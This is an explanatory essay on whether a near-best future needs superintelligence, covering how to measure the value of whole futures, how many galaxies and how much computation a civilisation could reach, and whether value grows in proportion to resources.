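# Whether a Near-Best Future Needs Superintelligence, and What Such a Future Could Be

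## The question and the terms it depends on

Whether a near-best future needs superintelligence depends on how much of the value a civilisation could create would be out of reach if it never built machines far more intelligent than people. Some writers think nearly all of it would be. Others think people could achieve most of that value, perhaps with better brains and modest tools. A few doubt that the value of a whole future can be divided into shares.

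Two imagined futures illustrate the question. In one, humanity ends war and poverty, repairs the damage it has done to Earth, and lasts as long as the Sun allows, with billions of free and happy people living on Earth and nearby. In the other, a civilisation descended from ours spreads through the reachable universe (everywhere that something leaving Earth now could ever reach, given the speed of light and the expansion of space) and fills it with many kinds of minds, most of them perhaps running on computers.

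Almost anyone would welcome the first future. It may have most of the second future's value, if what matters is that people live well and in peace, or it may have less than a billionth. MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays written partly with his fellow philosopher Fin Moorhouse, suggests that a galaxy's worth of flourishing could have billions of times the value of a future confined to our solar system. Whether getting from the first future to the second takes superintelligence or only a great deal of time is a separate question. A civilisation might settle other galaxies without ever building a superintelligence, or build one and not expand.

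### What counts as superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the usual definition of superintelligence in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". He counts social skills and wisdom among those fields, as well as creative work in science. Under this definition, a superintelligence could be a computer, a network of computers or a culture of brain tissue. The definition also leaves open whether a superintelligence has experiences, so it might add to the value of a future only through what it does, or also by having a life that goes well.

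A narrower definition works better for asking what a civilisation loses by not building certain machines. In this sense, a superintelligence is a machine intelligence far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. The definition excludes enhanced humans, who have raised their abilities through genetics, drugs or implants. It also excludes emulated brains, which are computer models of particular human brains, detailed enough to think as the originals did. Either might in time become superintelligent in Bostrom's wider sense. The distinction matters because a society could refuse to build superintelligent machines and still permit both enhanced humans and emulated brains. If they can do the same work as the machines, the society loses much less by refusing.

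A milder possibility is very close collaboration between people and computers. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the British mathematician I. J. Good expected such collaboration to produce the best intellectual feats until an ultraintelligent machine existed, with the computer supplying speed and accuracy and the person supplying imagination.

Bostrom does not count large organisations as superintelligences. Some people think superintelligence is already here, because a company or a scientific community can do things no individual can. Bostrom replies that such bodies are not intellects and are worse than a single brain at many things, such as holding a real-time conversation. *Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's later work, adds that organisations are slow compared with their members. If someone steals chewing gum from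 a shop, an employee may stop the thief, but no faster than any other person would, and the company can help only through procedures it worked out beforehand.

As of late 2026 no AI system meets the definition, but the gap has narrowed quickly. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports Anthropic's statement that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's codebase in September. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have persuaded insiders that superintelligence is imminent. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They would rather never build it than lose control of the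 future, but they did not say where the first limit should sit, as *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out. How much a permanent limit would sacrifice depends on how much value can be reached only with AI more capable than the limit allows.

### A scale for whole futures

Talking about "most of the value" requires a way to measure the value of a future, and it is not obvious that there is one. MacAskill and Moorhouse borrow theirs from decision theory. They set the value of extinction at 0 and the value of a best feasible future at 1. Extinction means that the human population falls to zero and no morally valuable successor takes its place. A best feasible future is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so there is only a one in ten thousand chance of a better outcome.

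Gambles then fix everything in between. Take some future F and compare it with a lottery that yields a best feasible future with probability *p* and extinction otherwise. If *p* is close to 1 the lottery is better than F, and if *p* is close to 0 it is worse. At some probability in the middle the two are equally good, and that probability is the value of F:

v(F) = *p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

So a future is worth 0.5 if it is exactly as good as an even gamble between the best feasible future and extinction.

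Suppose F is the peaceful civilisation near the Sun, and someone judges, after much thought, that it is as good as a lottery with a 20% chance of the best feasible future and an 80% chance of extinction. F is then worth 0.2 to that person. Moving from extinction to F gains 0.2, and moving from F to the best feasible future gains 0.8, four times as much. A future can be wonderful for everyone in it and still score low, because the score measures where that future falls between extinction and the best feasible future.

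The scale also extends below zero. If a coin toss between a dystopia and a best feasible future is exactly as good as extinction, the dystopia is worth −1, because the two outcomes average to zero.

On this scale, a mostly-great future is worth at least 0.5, and a near-best future, which the series also calls a eutopia, is worth at least 0.9. A 60% chance of a near-best future with a 40% chance of extinction is therefore worth at least 0.54 (0.6 × 0.9), which is better than the certainty of any future worth less than 0.5. MacAskill and Moorhouse admit that this does not seem intuitively obvious when the certain future is a splendid one. They add that a person can think the gamble better, and hope for it, but still think it very wrong to take such a risk on behalf of everyone else.

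Some moral views cannot be placed on the scale. The construction requires that, of any two prospects, either one is better or they are equally good. Views that treat some futures as incomparable violate this requirement, though the philosopher Erik Carlson has shown that certain views of this kind still permit measurement. The construction also requires that some probability always makes the lottery exactly as good as F. Someone who thinks no amount of happiness could make up for one life of torture will deny this, because for them any chance of the torture, however small, makes the lottery worse than F. Other people reject the idea that a future can be good impartially, from no one's point of view in particular, and for them the question has no answer such as "30%".

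Plenty of views fit the scale, including many on which right action depends on more than producing good outcomes. The scale also doesn't presuppose objective moral facts. An antirealist, who denies that such facts exist, can read "better" as what they would prefer after ideal reflection.

### Needed for what, and by when

People who say that superintelligence is needed have meant quite different things. Good opened his paper by claiming that "the survival of man" depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. This is the strongest version, because it makes any future value above zero depend on the machine. A weaker claim is that people can survive without superintelligence but cannot have a good future, with lives clearly worth living. A still weaker claim is that they can have a good future without it, but not a mostly-great one. In 2022 Nate Soares, a researcher at the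 Machine Intelligence Research Institute, used a higher bar than "mostly-great", reserving the label "strong utopia" for outcomes that realise at least 95% of the future's potential value.

The claim gets easier to defend as the bar for a near-best future rises. If no future without superintelligence can reach 50%, then none can reach 95%, but the reverse does not hold. An argument that unaided humans could reach 70% would refute the claim about mostly-great futures but not the claim about 95%. Much apparent disagreement may come only from people using different bars. In ordinary speech, "most of the value" is closer to the 50% bar, and the stakes are highest for that version of the claim.

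Whether a great future needs superintelligence is a separate question from when to build it. Good wanted it built early, but someone could agree that a great future needs it eventually and still think that a century's delay would sacrifice almost nothing, since the stars will still be there. Permanent renunciation, which means never building superintelligence, is therefore a very different policy from waiting until people know how to build it safely, and an argument against renunciation does not by itself count against waiting.

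Superintelligence could be necessary for a mostly-great future without being sufficient for one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), also by MacAskill and Moorhouse, disputes the common view that the outcome depends entirely on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals that people intend. On that view, if alignment fails, humanity loses control for good, and if it succeeds, the aligned systems solve all the other problems. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that whoever controls an aligned superintelligence might use it to seize power, and that societies may have to settle the rights of digital minds and the ownership of resources in space before they have an aligned superintelligence to advise them. If they are right, a mostly-great future could remain unlikely even with superintelligence.

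"Needed" can also be a claim about possibility or about likelihood. It could mean that no future without superintelligence reaches 0.5, which one credible counterexample would disprove. It could also mean that such futures usually fall well short of 0.5, so that their average is low. A single counterexample would be only weak evidence against this claim, and the dispute would be about probabilities. The second reading is more plausible but harder to test.

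Finally, a civilisation could need superintelligence without needing it to be in charge. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in November 2026 that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. In *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, Castro (2026) saw two questions in the dispute: whether machines should govern people, and whether people should let machines do more of the work, analysis and decision-making on their own. A civilisation might rely on superintelligent scientists and engineers while people keep every political decision. The claim that superintelligence is needed does not settle whether that arrangement could last.

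### The denominator

The denominator of the fraction is harder to settle than the numerator. It is the value of the best feasible future, meaning the best that could realistically happen, and it depends on whether superintelligence is possible and whether anyone could make it safe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best future without superintelligence contains 10 units of value and the best with it contains 1,000. If safe superintelligence is feasible, a civilisation that does as well as it can without it achieves 1% of what was possible. If superintelligence is impossible, or would always end in disaster, the same civilisation with the same lives in it achieves 100%.

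Taken literally, the percentile definition lets safe superintelligence set the benchmark even if it is very unlikely. If futures with safe superintelligence are better than all the others and together have a probability above one in ten thousand, the 99.99th percentile falls among them. Somebody who thinks the chance of safe superintelligence is only one in a thousand should still measure every other future against those futures. However, the relevant probabilities are those of an observer much better informed than anyone alive. If that observer would know that superintelligence can never be safe, the benchmark drops to the smaller figure.

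Nobody has that observer's knowledge, and averaging over one's uncertainty can easily mislead. Suppose the chance that safe superintelligence is feasible is one half, and that a civilisation without it has 10 units of value either way. If safe superintelligence is feasible, the best achievable amount is 1,000 units, so the civilisation gets 1% of it. If it isn't feasible, the best achievable amount is 10 units, so the civilisation gets 100%. The average of the two percentages is 50.5%, which sounds like a mostly-great future, but they are percentages of different amounts. Dividing the civilisation's 10 units by the average best achievable amount, 505, gives about 2%. This second calculation is the better guide for deciding whether to give up superintelligence, because it reflects how much value the decision might lose.

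MacAskill and Moorhouse treat the best feasible future as a fixed benchmark, because otherwise it would move further away whenever something improved every outcome at once. Physical impossibility lowers this benchmark, but a civilisation's decision not to try something does not. If such decisions did lower it, a society that permanently banned superintelligence could count the best future still open to it as near-best, and any society could reach perfection by forbidding whatever would be better. Some cases are harder to classify, such as a superintelligence that is safe in principle but that no actual human institution would ever build safely.

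### How the question took shape

Good supplied the first half of the argument in the 1960s. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, which could do the same. The result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. Good concluded that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world and valued the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". But he was unsure whether that value would be positive or negative, because the human race might become redundant.

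Good was thinking about the prospects of the human race. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) brought to prominence the comparison with what the universe could hold. It starts from the thought that stars are now burning energy that an advanced civilisation could use to support worthwhile lives. Even on Bostrom's most cautious estimate, each second of delay loses more than ten trillion potential lives. Yet he concluded that someone who wants the greatest total well-being should put safety before speed, because a small risk of never settling the stars outweighs a long delay in doing so. His argument rests on advanced technology and space settlement. It shows that superintelligence is needed only if we add the premise that a civilisation without it could not settle space, or could not do so well.

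According to an online encyclopedia entry on *astronomical waste*, Bostrom used his title phrase to mean the value lost if expansion comes late, but writers who cite it now usually mean the value lost if expansion fails or goes wrong. The newer sense is the one relevant to permanent renunciation.

In 2022, Soares argued that giving up superintelligence for good would make the future far worse than it could be, even though he expected the first attempts to build it to end in catastrophe. *Better Futures* then shifted attention from whether humanity survives to how well it does if it survives. In MacAskill's example, humanity has an 80% chance of surviving this century, and its future if it survives is 10% as good as a best feasible one. If a best feasible future is worth 1 and extinction 0, removing all the risk would add 0.02 in expected value (0.2 × 0.1). Raising the value of surviving futures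 from 10% to 100% would add 0.72 (0.8 × 0.9), which is 36 times as much. MacAskill says these figures are close to his own views, but he ranks the two aims as roughly equal priorities because he is unsure how much anyone can do to improve the surviving futures.

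## How much matter, energy and computation a civilisation could reach

The value of a best feasible future depends partly on the resources available to build it. Even if space is infinite, the reachable universe is finite, and the philosopher Toby Ord (2021) calculates its size in *The Edges of Our Universe*.

### Why the reachable universe is finite

Distant galaxies are receding because the space between them and us is expanding, and a galaxy twice as far away recedes twice as fast. Gravity holds the Milky Way together with the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group, so those will stay within reach. Everything further out is moving away at an increasing speed, which cosmologists attribute to dark energy, an unidentified form of energy that fills space. In the standard model, the distances between galaxy groups will eventually double every 12 billion years.

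A light signal that leaves Earth today therefore makes less and less headway. Imagine a map of the galaxies that stretches as space does, so that each galaxy keeps its place on it. The signal always crosses one light year of space per year. Once lengths have doubled, though, a light year covers only half as much of the map, and after another doubling only a quarter. The total behaves like 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which never gets past 2 however many terms it has. In symbols, the furthest point on the map that light can reach is

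reach = ∫ c dt / a(t), from now into the infinite future

where c is the speed of light and a(t) is the factor by which space has stretched by time t. The integral is finite when a(t) grows exponentially. Ord gets 16.5 billion light years in today's distances. Some galaxies inside that limit are already receding faster than light (this happens beyond 14.4 billion light years), but a signal can still catch the nearer ones, because the expansion carries the signal outwards too.

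A sphere of that radius holds about 20 billion galaxies, less than 5% of those now observable. Ord estimates that they contain between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. Papers from Forethought, the research group where MacAskill and Moorhouse work, use the same number of galaxies as Ord and 10²² stars, the middle of his range, though the real number of stars could easily be several times higher or lower. Each year, the expansion of the universe carries about three more galaxies out of reach.

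A spacecraft travelling at a steady fraction of light speed could cover that fraction of the distance light can, so the volume it can reach falls with the cube of its speed. At a tenth of light speed, a civilisation could reach a thousandth of the matter that light can, or some 20 million galaxies. Below about 0.2% of light speed, it might never leave the Milky Way. A traveller or message that has to return can go at most 8.2 billion light years away, and only about 2 billion galaxies lie within that distance. In roughly 150 billion years, each group of galaxies will have permanently lost contact with all the others.

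All of this assumes that dark energy keeps a constant density. This corresponds to *w* = −1, where *w* is the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. When Ord wrote, measurements put *w* within about 10% of −1. If *w* is between −1 and −1/3, the reachable universe is still finite. If *w* were below −1, the expansion would eventually tear apart galaxies, planets and atoms, and a civilisation might have much less time. If it were above −1/3, the number of reachable galaxies would be unlimited. Ord doubts that this would bring unlimited resources, because most matter may have decayed before anyone arrived and other civilisations would presumably be expanding from elsewhere.

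The energy inside the sphere is about 10⁷⁰ joules, counting mass as energy. About 69% of that is dark energy, which nobody knows how to use. Of the matter, about 98% is either dark matter or gas spread so thinly between galaxies that it may be useless. Stars turn less than 0.1% of their mass into light over their lives, while matter falling into a black hole through the disc of gas around it would release 5.7% of its mass as energy. The usable total is uncertain by several orders of magnitude. Still, by Ord's figures, the stars within reach put out 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts, compared with the roughly 12 trillion watts humanity now controls.

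### A design for settling other galaxies

Whether anyone could reach these resources is a question of engineering, and *Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013) gives the most detailed answer. Armstrong and Sandberg wanted to sharpen the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no aliens if intelligent life is common, by showing that travelling between galaxies is not much harder than travelling between stars. They ask what known physics permits and what people could plausibly build in the long run, assuming that humans will eventually be able to do anything nature does and that any task that can be performed can also be automated.

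Armstrong and Sandberg propose collecting most of the Sun's 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts with a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate mirrors and collectors in orbit around it. The material comes from Mercury. Half the planet's mass, spread over a sphere with the radius of its orbit, gives almost 4 kilograms per square metre, enough for a layer of iron half a millimetre thick. Construction starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury's surface. A tenth of their power is used to launch rock into space, where factories spend five years turning it into collectors and moving them into place. The collectors beam power back to the mines, which then dig faster, so the whole planet is used up in about 31 years, most of it in the last four.

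The payload is a von Neumann probe, a machine that can build copies of itself and many other things from whatever material it finds on arrival. Armstrong and Sandberg give it a mass of 30 grams, including its AI and manipulator arms. They cite the acorn as a precedent, since it can weigh as little as a gram and still grow into an oak that produces more acorns. Their upper bound is 500 tonnes, taken from a cautious 1980 design.

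Fixed launchers near the Sun, such as long electromagnetic guns, accelerate the probes, because rockets are inefficient for this when they must carry their own fuel. Braking is harder because there is no launcher at the destination. The probe has to carry a rocket to slow down, and the fuel it needs grows steeply with speed. With nuclear fission, a probe needs a mass of about 31 tonnes to bring 30 grams to a stop from half the speed of light. From 99% of light speed, a fission rocket would have to be heavier than Jupiter, so each speed needs a different fuel.

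| Braking rocket | Launch speed (share of light speed) | Launch mass | Galaxies in range | Probes per galaxy | Time to collect the energy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fission | 50% | 35 tonnes | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| Fusion | 80% | 15 tonnes | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| Antimatter | 99% | 5 kg | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

The last column assumes that the swarm turns a third of the Sun's output into useful power and that the launchers waste half of it. The paper's title comes from the fusion case. With 500-tonne payloads, the times rise to between about 900 and 11,400 years, which is still very short on a cosmic scale. On arrival, each probe builds a swarm around a new star and sends copies to the rest of its galaxy, so two or three generations of probes can reach nearly every star.

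The table's figure of 4.1 billion galaxies is consistent with Ord's 20 billion. Armstrong and Sandberg count only bright galaxies, which are fewer than half of those in Ord's estimate. Their probes also coast, and the expansion of space gradually slows them, so even the fastest can reach only about half the volume that light could.

Armstrong and Sandberg consider the efficiency of the rockets and the amount of dust between galaxies to be the weakest parts of the design. At 99% of light speed, a dust grain of about a billionth of a gram hits with the force of a grenade. The number of probes needed for one to get through is exp(*dAρ*), where *d* is the distance, *A* the probe's cross-section and *ρ* the density of dangerous grains. For the most distant galaxies this comes to 31, which they round up to 40. Because the density is in the exponent, ten times as much dust would raise 31 to its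 tenth power, or more than 700 trillion probes per galaxy. They warn that it would then be hard to get beyond the Local Group. But by their own formula, the number of slower probes needed would rise from below 2 to at most about a thousand. Heavy dust might therefore put the outer part of a civilisation's range out of reach but still leave it hundreds of millions of galaxies.

### How much machine intelligence the design assumes

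The design needs AI, but nothing in it requires superintelligence. A probe has to choose a landing site, extract materials, build factories and a swarm of collectors, and repair itself, all without help, because a question sent home would take millions of years to arrive. This takes broad and reliable engineering ability, but not obviously ability far beyond that of the best human engineers. The 500-tonne design of 1980 assumed only basic AI. Armstrong and Sandberg interpret AI loosely, so that programmed living cells or modified animal brains would do. Even a ship full of human couples with a factory on board would count as a von Neumann probe, though it would weigh thousands of tonnes and its crew would have to deal with social problems.

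The 30-gram probe could in principle carry emulated people instead, since storage would not be an obstacle. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the connections in a human brain would take up about 100 terabytes. One gram of the best imaginable storage medium, a diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom, could hold emulations of roughly the population of Britain, together with all the world's data.

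Inventing the probes is a separate task from operating them. Armstrong and Sandberg expect the technology to arrive over "the next few millennia, one way or another", but they don't say who would do the research. Their paper is good evidence that physics permits settlement on this scale, but much weaker evidence about whether humans could carry it out without superintelligence.

### From energy to computation

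If most future minds run on computers, their number depends on how much computation a given stock of matter and energy can support. Energy limits the speed of computation, because a system with energy *E* needs at least a time of πħ/2*E* to change from one distinguishable state to another, where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π. In 2000 the physicist Seth Lloyd applied this limit to a one-kilogram computer that uses all its mass-energy for computing, and got about 5 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. No real machine will come close, but the limit is so high that speed is unlikely to be the constraint.

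Erasing information is the more serious constraint. A bit that could be 0 or 1 has two possible states, and resetting it to 0 leaves one. The total disorder of the world, its entropy, cannot fall, so the entropy that leaves the bit has to go somewhere else. If it goes into surroundings at temperature *T*, it takes heat with it, and someone has to supply at least

E = kT ln 2

of energy per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant. This is Landauer's limit. The coldest surroundings available across most of space today are the faint radiation left over from the Big Bang, at 2.7 degrees above absolute zero. At that temperature, one joule pays for about 4 × 10²² erasures.

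Computers can avoid much of this energy use. A reversible computation keeps its intermediate results, copies out the answer and then runs backwards to its starting point, so it erases nothing. But errors occur in any physical memory, and correcting them means erasing bits. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) conclude in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* that even a civilisation at the limits of what physics permits must keep using energy for some erasures and will eventually run out.

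Sandberg and colleagues then propose saving energy until the universe is colder, when it could support more computation. As space expands, the background radiation cools, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a floor of roughly 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, which the accelerating expansion maintains. Landauer's limit falls in proportion to temperature, so a joule saved until then would allow 10³⁰ times as many erasures as it would now. The mass of the Earth, used as energy at that time, would support more computation than the whole observable universe would if used today. They suggest that advanced aliens may be waiting for this colder era, and call this aestivation, after the way some animals sleep through a hot summer.

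Even they don't think the full factor of 10³⁰ is practical, because near the final temperature a computer the size of a supercluster (a huge grouping of galaxies) would need some 10¹⁷ years to shed the heat from erasing a single bit. They think a temperature of 10⁻⁸ degrees above absolute zero is more realistic, and at that temperature each erasure would take a few hundred million times less energy than it does now. A supercluster computing at that temperature, using as much power as one large present-day power station produces, could make about 10⁹³ erasures before its energy ran out. If ordinary matter decays within 10³³ years, the civilisation would have to compute faster, and so at a higher temperature, and could make about 10⁸⁰ erasures.

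### Whether it pays to wait for the cold

Charles Bennett, a physicist who helped found the study of the thermodynamics of computing, and two co-authors disputed the argument for waiting in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019). They say that the scarce resource is negentropy, the gap between a system's present entropy and its maximum possible entropy. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of memory at any temperature.

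Suppose a civilisation has a hot body and a cold one. An engine running between them can power a machine that moves entropy from a computer's memory into the colder body until the two temperatures are equal. The number of bits it can erase is (S_max − S)/(k ln 2), where S is the total entropy of the two bodies at the start and S_max is their total entropy at the end. The formula does not include the temperature of the background radiation because none of the entropy goes there. Today's universe has many hot and cold objects that are far from equilibrium, so it can still absorb a lot of entropy from erased bits.

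Bennett and colleagues agree that a colder background helps much later, once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has used up every thermodynamic difference within it. Until then, it can compute as much as it likes without losing the later benefit, provided it stores the waste entropy itself. Their objection therefore removes the reason to wait but leaves open how much computation is ultimately possible. They also concede that both sides rely on a crude model of the background radiation, which a fuller treatment might overturn.

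Sandberg confirmed to the critics that they had summarised his argument fairly, but he and his co-authors do not appear to have published a reply. One reader of the blog Overcoming Bias defended waiting, then realised they had mistakenly assumed that energy was the scarce resource. Ord mentions the objection in a note and keeps the colder-universe figures as an upper bound, adding that hardware may not work at such temperatures. The economist Robin Hanson, another of the critics, points out in Overcoming Bias' *Aliens Need Not Wait To Be Active* that each operation wastes less negentropy the longer it takes, which is a reason to start early and compute slowly rather than to wait.

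On either account, the total is finite if dark energy is constant. Krauss and Starkman (2000), in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, concluded that no civilisation in such a universe can last forever unless strong gravity somehow allows life or information to pass into other regions of space.

### Why exponential growth has to end

These limits are remote, but they would much sooner constrain a civilisation that expects its economy to keep growing by a fixed percentage each year, as Sandberg and Manheim (2021) show in *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?*. Growth of 2% a year multiplies output over 100,000 years by 1.02¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁶⁰. World output is now around 100 trillion dollars a year, so it would reach about 10⁸⁷⁴ dollars a year. In that time nobody could travel much beyond the Milky Way, which with its surroundings has a mass of about 3 × 10⁴² kilograms. Each kilogram, dark matter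 included, would have to yield more than 10⁸³¹ dollars a year on average.

Expansion into space cannot keep up indefinitely with any fixed percentage rate of growth. A civilisation spreading at the speed of light fills a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, so after *t* years the volume is growing at a rate of 3/*t* a year. That is 2% after 150 years, 0.3% after a thousand, and 0.003% after 100,000. Over billions of years, the expansion of space stops the total within reach from growing at all.

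Sandberg and Manheim make the extremely generous assumption that people instantly turned all the mass of the galaxy into 4 × 10⁴⁰ human beings, each producing a million dollars of value a year. Over 100,000 years, the average annual return on everything humanity could invest today would be 0.08%. It would be 0.1% if each person produced as much as the whole world does now, and only about 0.3% if each produced 10¹⁰⁰ dollars a year.

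Growth doesn't have to come from more matter. People can also arrange the same matter in better ways, as they do when they write software, and Sandberg and Manheim accept this. They calculate that the volume of the Milky Way could store at most 10¹³⁴ bits, so the number of possible arrangements is 2 raised to that power. This is vastly more than 10⁸⁶⁰, the factor to which 2% annual growth would compound over 100,000 years, so counting arrangements does not by itself rule out growth for that long. But the number is finite, so the improvements cannot go on forever if what people value depends on how matter is arranged. For growth to last even 100,000 years, some arrangements would have to be better than today's by a factor with hundreds of digits, and it is hard to think of anything people want that could improve so much. Sandberg and Manheim also argue that value of every kind is finite, which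 takes further premises.

### What the resources would be for

These figures measure physical resources, not value. Sandberg and colleagues estimate that a supercluster might store 10⁶⁹ bits, enough for the connections of about 10⁵⁴ human brains. Whether storing or running those brains would be good depends on what their lives would be like, and on whether one more good life adds as much value when 10⁵³ already exist as it would when there are few.

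Sandberg and colleagues defend a weaker claim, that nearly any goal benefits from more resources. Someone who wants happiness can use them to support more happy minds, and someone who wants knowledge can use them for thinking and storage. They make a large exception for goals that require contact, such as knowledge that a whole civilisation shares. Galaxies that fall permanently out of touch add little to such goals, so there is not much reason to expand beyond one supercluster. Ord suggests that a civilisation's aims might change as it expands. One that set out to bring life to a barren universe might find simple life everywhere and decide to look after it, which would make much of the matter within reach unavailable for building.

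A hundred billion people living around the Sun would use one of about 10²² stars. That fraction of the resources would yield the same fraction of the achievable value only if value grows in proportion to the resources used well.

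## How the value of a future depends on its size and quality

Whether value grows in proportion to resources is an ethical question. The most systematic treatment is *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), in which MacAskill and Moorhouse ask how wide a range of futures would be mostly great. The paper is part of Forethought's *Better Futures* series.

Their test case, common-sense utopia, is a fuller version of the peaceful future on and near Earth. A hundred billion people are alive at any time, all wonderfully happy. They can do almost anything that doesn't harm others and choose among many groups and cultures. Science still advances, and animals and digital minds suffer very little. Someone who mainly wants people to live as they choose will probably think this future is at least mostly great.

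A moral view is easygoing if many of the likely futures are mostly great on that view, and fussy if very few are, say under 1%. "Likely futures" here means those where humanity survives and nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome, whatever it is. A society that did aim at the best outcome might reach it even on a fussy view. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible views are fussy.

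### When value is proportional to resources

On a linear view, twice the resources, used equally well, produce twice the value. The standard example is total utilitarianism, on which the value of a future is the sum of everyone's wellbeing. A planet of happy people therefore adds the same value whether it is the only one or one of a trillion.

If the reachable universe contains 20 billion galaxies, an ideal society that fills only the Milky Way has one 20-billionth of the value of a best feasible future. Common-sense utopia, limited to a single star, has at most about 10⁻²² of that value. If value is measured by comparing gambles, this means that even a one in 10²¹ chance of a best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, would be better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia.

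A future could be wonderful and still have only a hundred-thousandth of the best feasible value. In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* (Moorhouse, 2026), a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum, Moorhouse said this framing might have a "missing mood" because it makes such a future sound barren. He wrote that all the joy, freedom and discovery in that future would be real, and could dwarf all the good that humanity has achieved so far.

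On a linear view, filling the reachable universe is necessary for a mostly-great future but not sufficient. Roughly,

v = s × q

where s is the share of the reachable resources that a civilisation uses, and q is the average value-efficiency of its uses (the value they produce per unit of resources) as a fraction of the highest feasible. A civilisation that uses 80% of the resources at 60% of the highest value-efficiency gets 0.48, which is just short of mostly great.

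The likely value of q depends on how much better the best uses of resources are than ordinary ones. Suppose a civilisation puts 1% of its resources into uses worth 1,000 units each and the rest into uses worth 1 unit each. The average is 10.99 units, or about 1.1% of the best. A distribution like this, in which a few cases far exceed all the others, is called fat-tailed. If value-efficiency is fat-tailed, free and happy people could fill every galaxy within reach and still achieve only a small part of the possible value.

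Linear views also imply that some arrangement of matter and energy produces the most value per unit of resources, and that a best future contains as many copies of it as possible. That arrangement might be as large as a planet that flourishes for an epoch, or as small as a brief experience of bliss on a computer the size of a sugar cube. People who find endless copies repellent because they value variety across the whole universe are rejecting the premise that each region counts separately.

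### The evidence for fat tails

Wealth, city sizes, scientific citations and the cost-effectiveness of health programmes all have fat-tailed distributions. These examples show that the pattern is common, but they concern things that are useful or popular rather than good in themselves.

The philosopher Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have given up the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. Dostoevsky thought that a few seconds of the bliss he felt with his epilepsy could be worth ten years of life. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that both men were exaggerating, but add that the two had very similar brains, and that other kinds of minds might be capable of much better experiences.

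The numbers come from a pilot survey by Gómez-Emilsson and Percy (2023), in *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis*. They hypothesize that the most intense pleasures and pains open to people are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest. In 2019 they asked workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to recall their two most intense pleasures and estimate how many times more intense the first was than the second. They asked the same about pain. After removing 13 likely bots, they had 97 respondents. The median answer was 2 for both pleasure and pain. They excluded ratios of 100 or more as probably not meant literally, and the highest answer they kept was 99.

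If every step down a person's list halved the intensity, six or seven steps would cover a factor of a hundred. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy also simulated people who each remember 10, 100 or 1,000 experiences. The simulations matched the real answers better when the experiences followed a fat-tailed distribution than when they followed a bell curve. However, they rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1 before comparing them, so this test compared the shapes of the distributions and not the size of the ratios.

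This evidence is weak because the sample is small and the method relies on people's memories and their ability to express differences in intensity as a ratio. Among respondents whose ratios were otherwise usable, about one in six rated their second most intense experience above their most intense one on a separate scale from 0 to 10. More than 85% of the rest gave a larger ratio than their own ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people squeeze extreme experiences into the top of the scale, but exaggerated ratios would produce the same pattern. They call their support for the hypothesis tentative and recommend a larger survey.

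They also discuss an evolutionary argument against their hypothesis. Intense feelings presumably use energy, so natural selection should have made feelings only just strong enough to get us to act. They answer that many separate causes of pleasure or pain can occasionally coincide, so the capacity for feeling must be much greater than everyday life requires.

A human brain uses about the same power in ecstasy as in boredom, so if intensity is what matters, a hundredfold range of intensity would mean nearly a hundredfold range of value-efficiency, or value per unit of energy. But people who could choose their own experiences would have selfish reasons to choose very good ones, which would raise the average even if nobody was trying to make the universe better.

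MacAskill and Moorhouse make two further arguments. The first is that future beings could do an astronomical number of things with matter, nearly all of them worthless. This is true of arrangements picked at random, but people do not pick at random. The second is that someone unsure whether the tail is fat should still expect a fat-tailed distribution, because mixing a thin tail with a fat one produces a fat one. This is correct, and it means that extreme uses may contain most of the expected value, but it does not make the actual tail any more likely to be fat. Someone who is 90% sure that ordinary good uses are more than half as good as the best should be about 90% sure that a universe full of ordinary good uses would be mostly great.

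### Fanaticism

Philosophers call a view fanatical if it implies that a tiny chance of enormous value is better than the certainty of something wonderful. Linear views are fanatical. MacAskill and Moorhouse compare the certainty of common-sense utopia with a gamble that has a 0.001% chance of a near-best future and otherwise ends in extinction. The gamble is worth at least 0.00001 × 0.9, or 9 × 10⁻⁶. If common-sense utopia is worth 10⁻²², the gamble is worth almost 10¹⁷ times as much.

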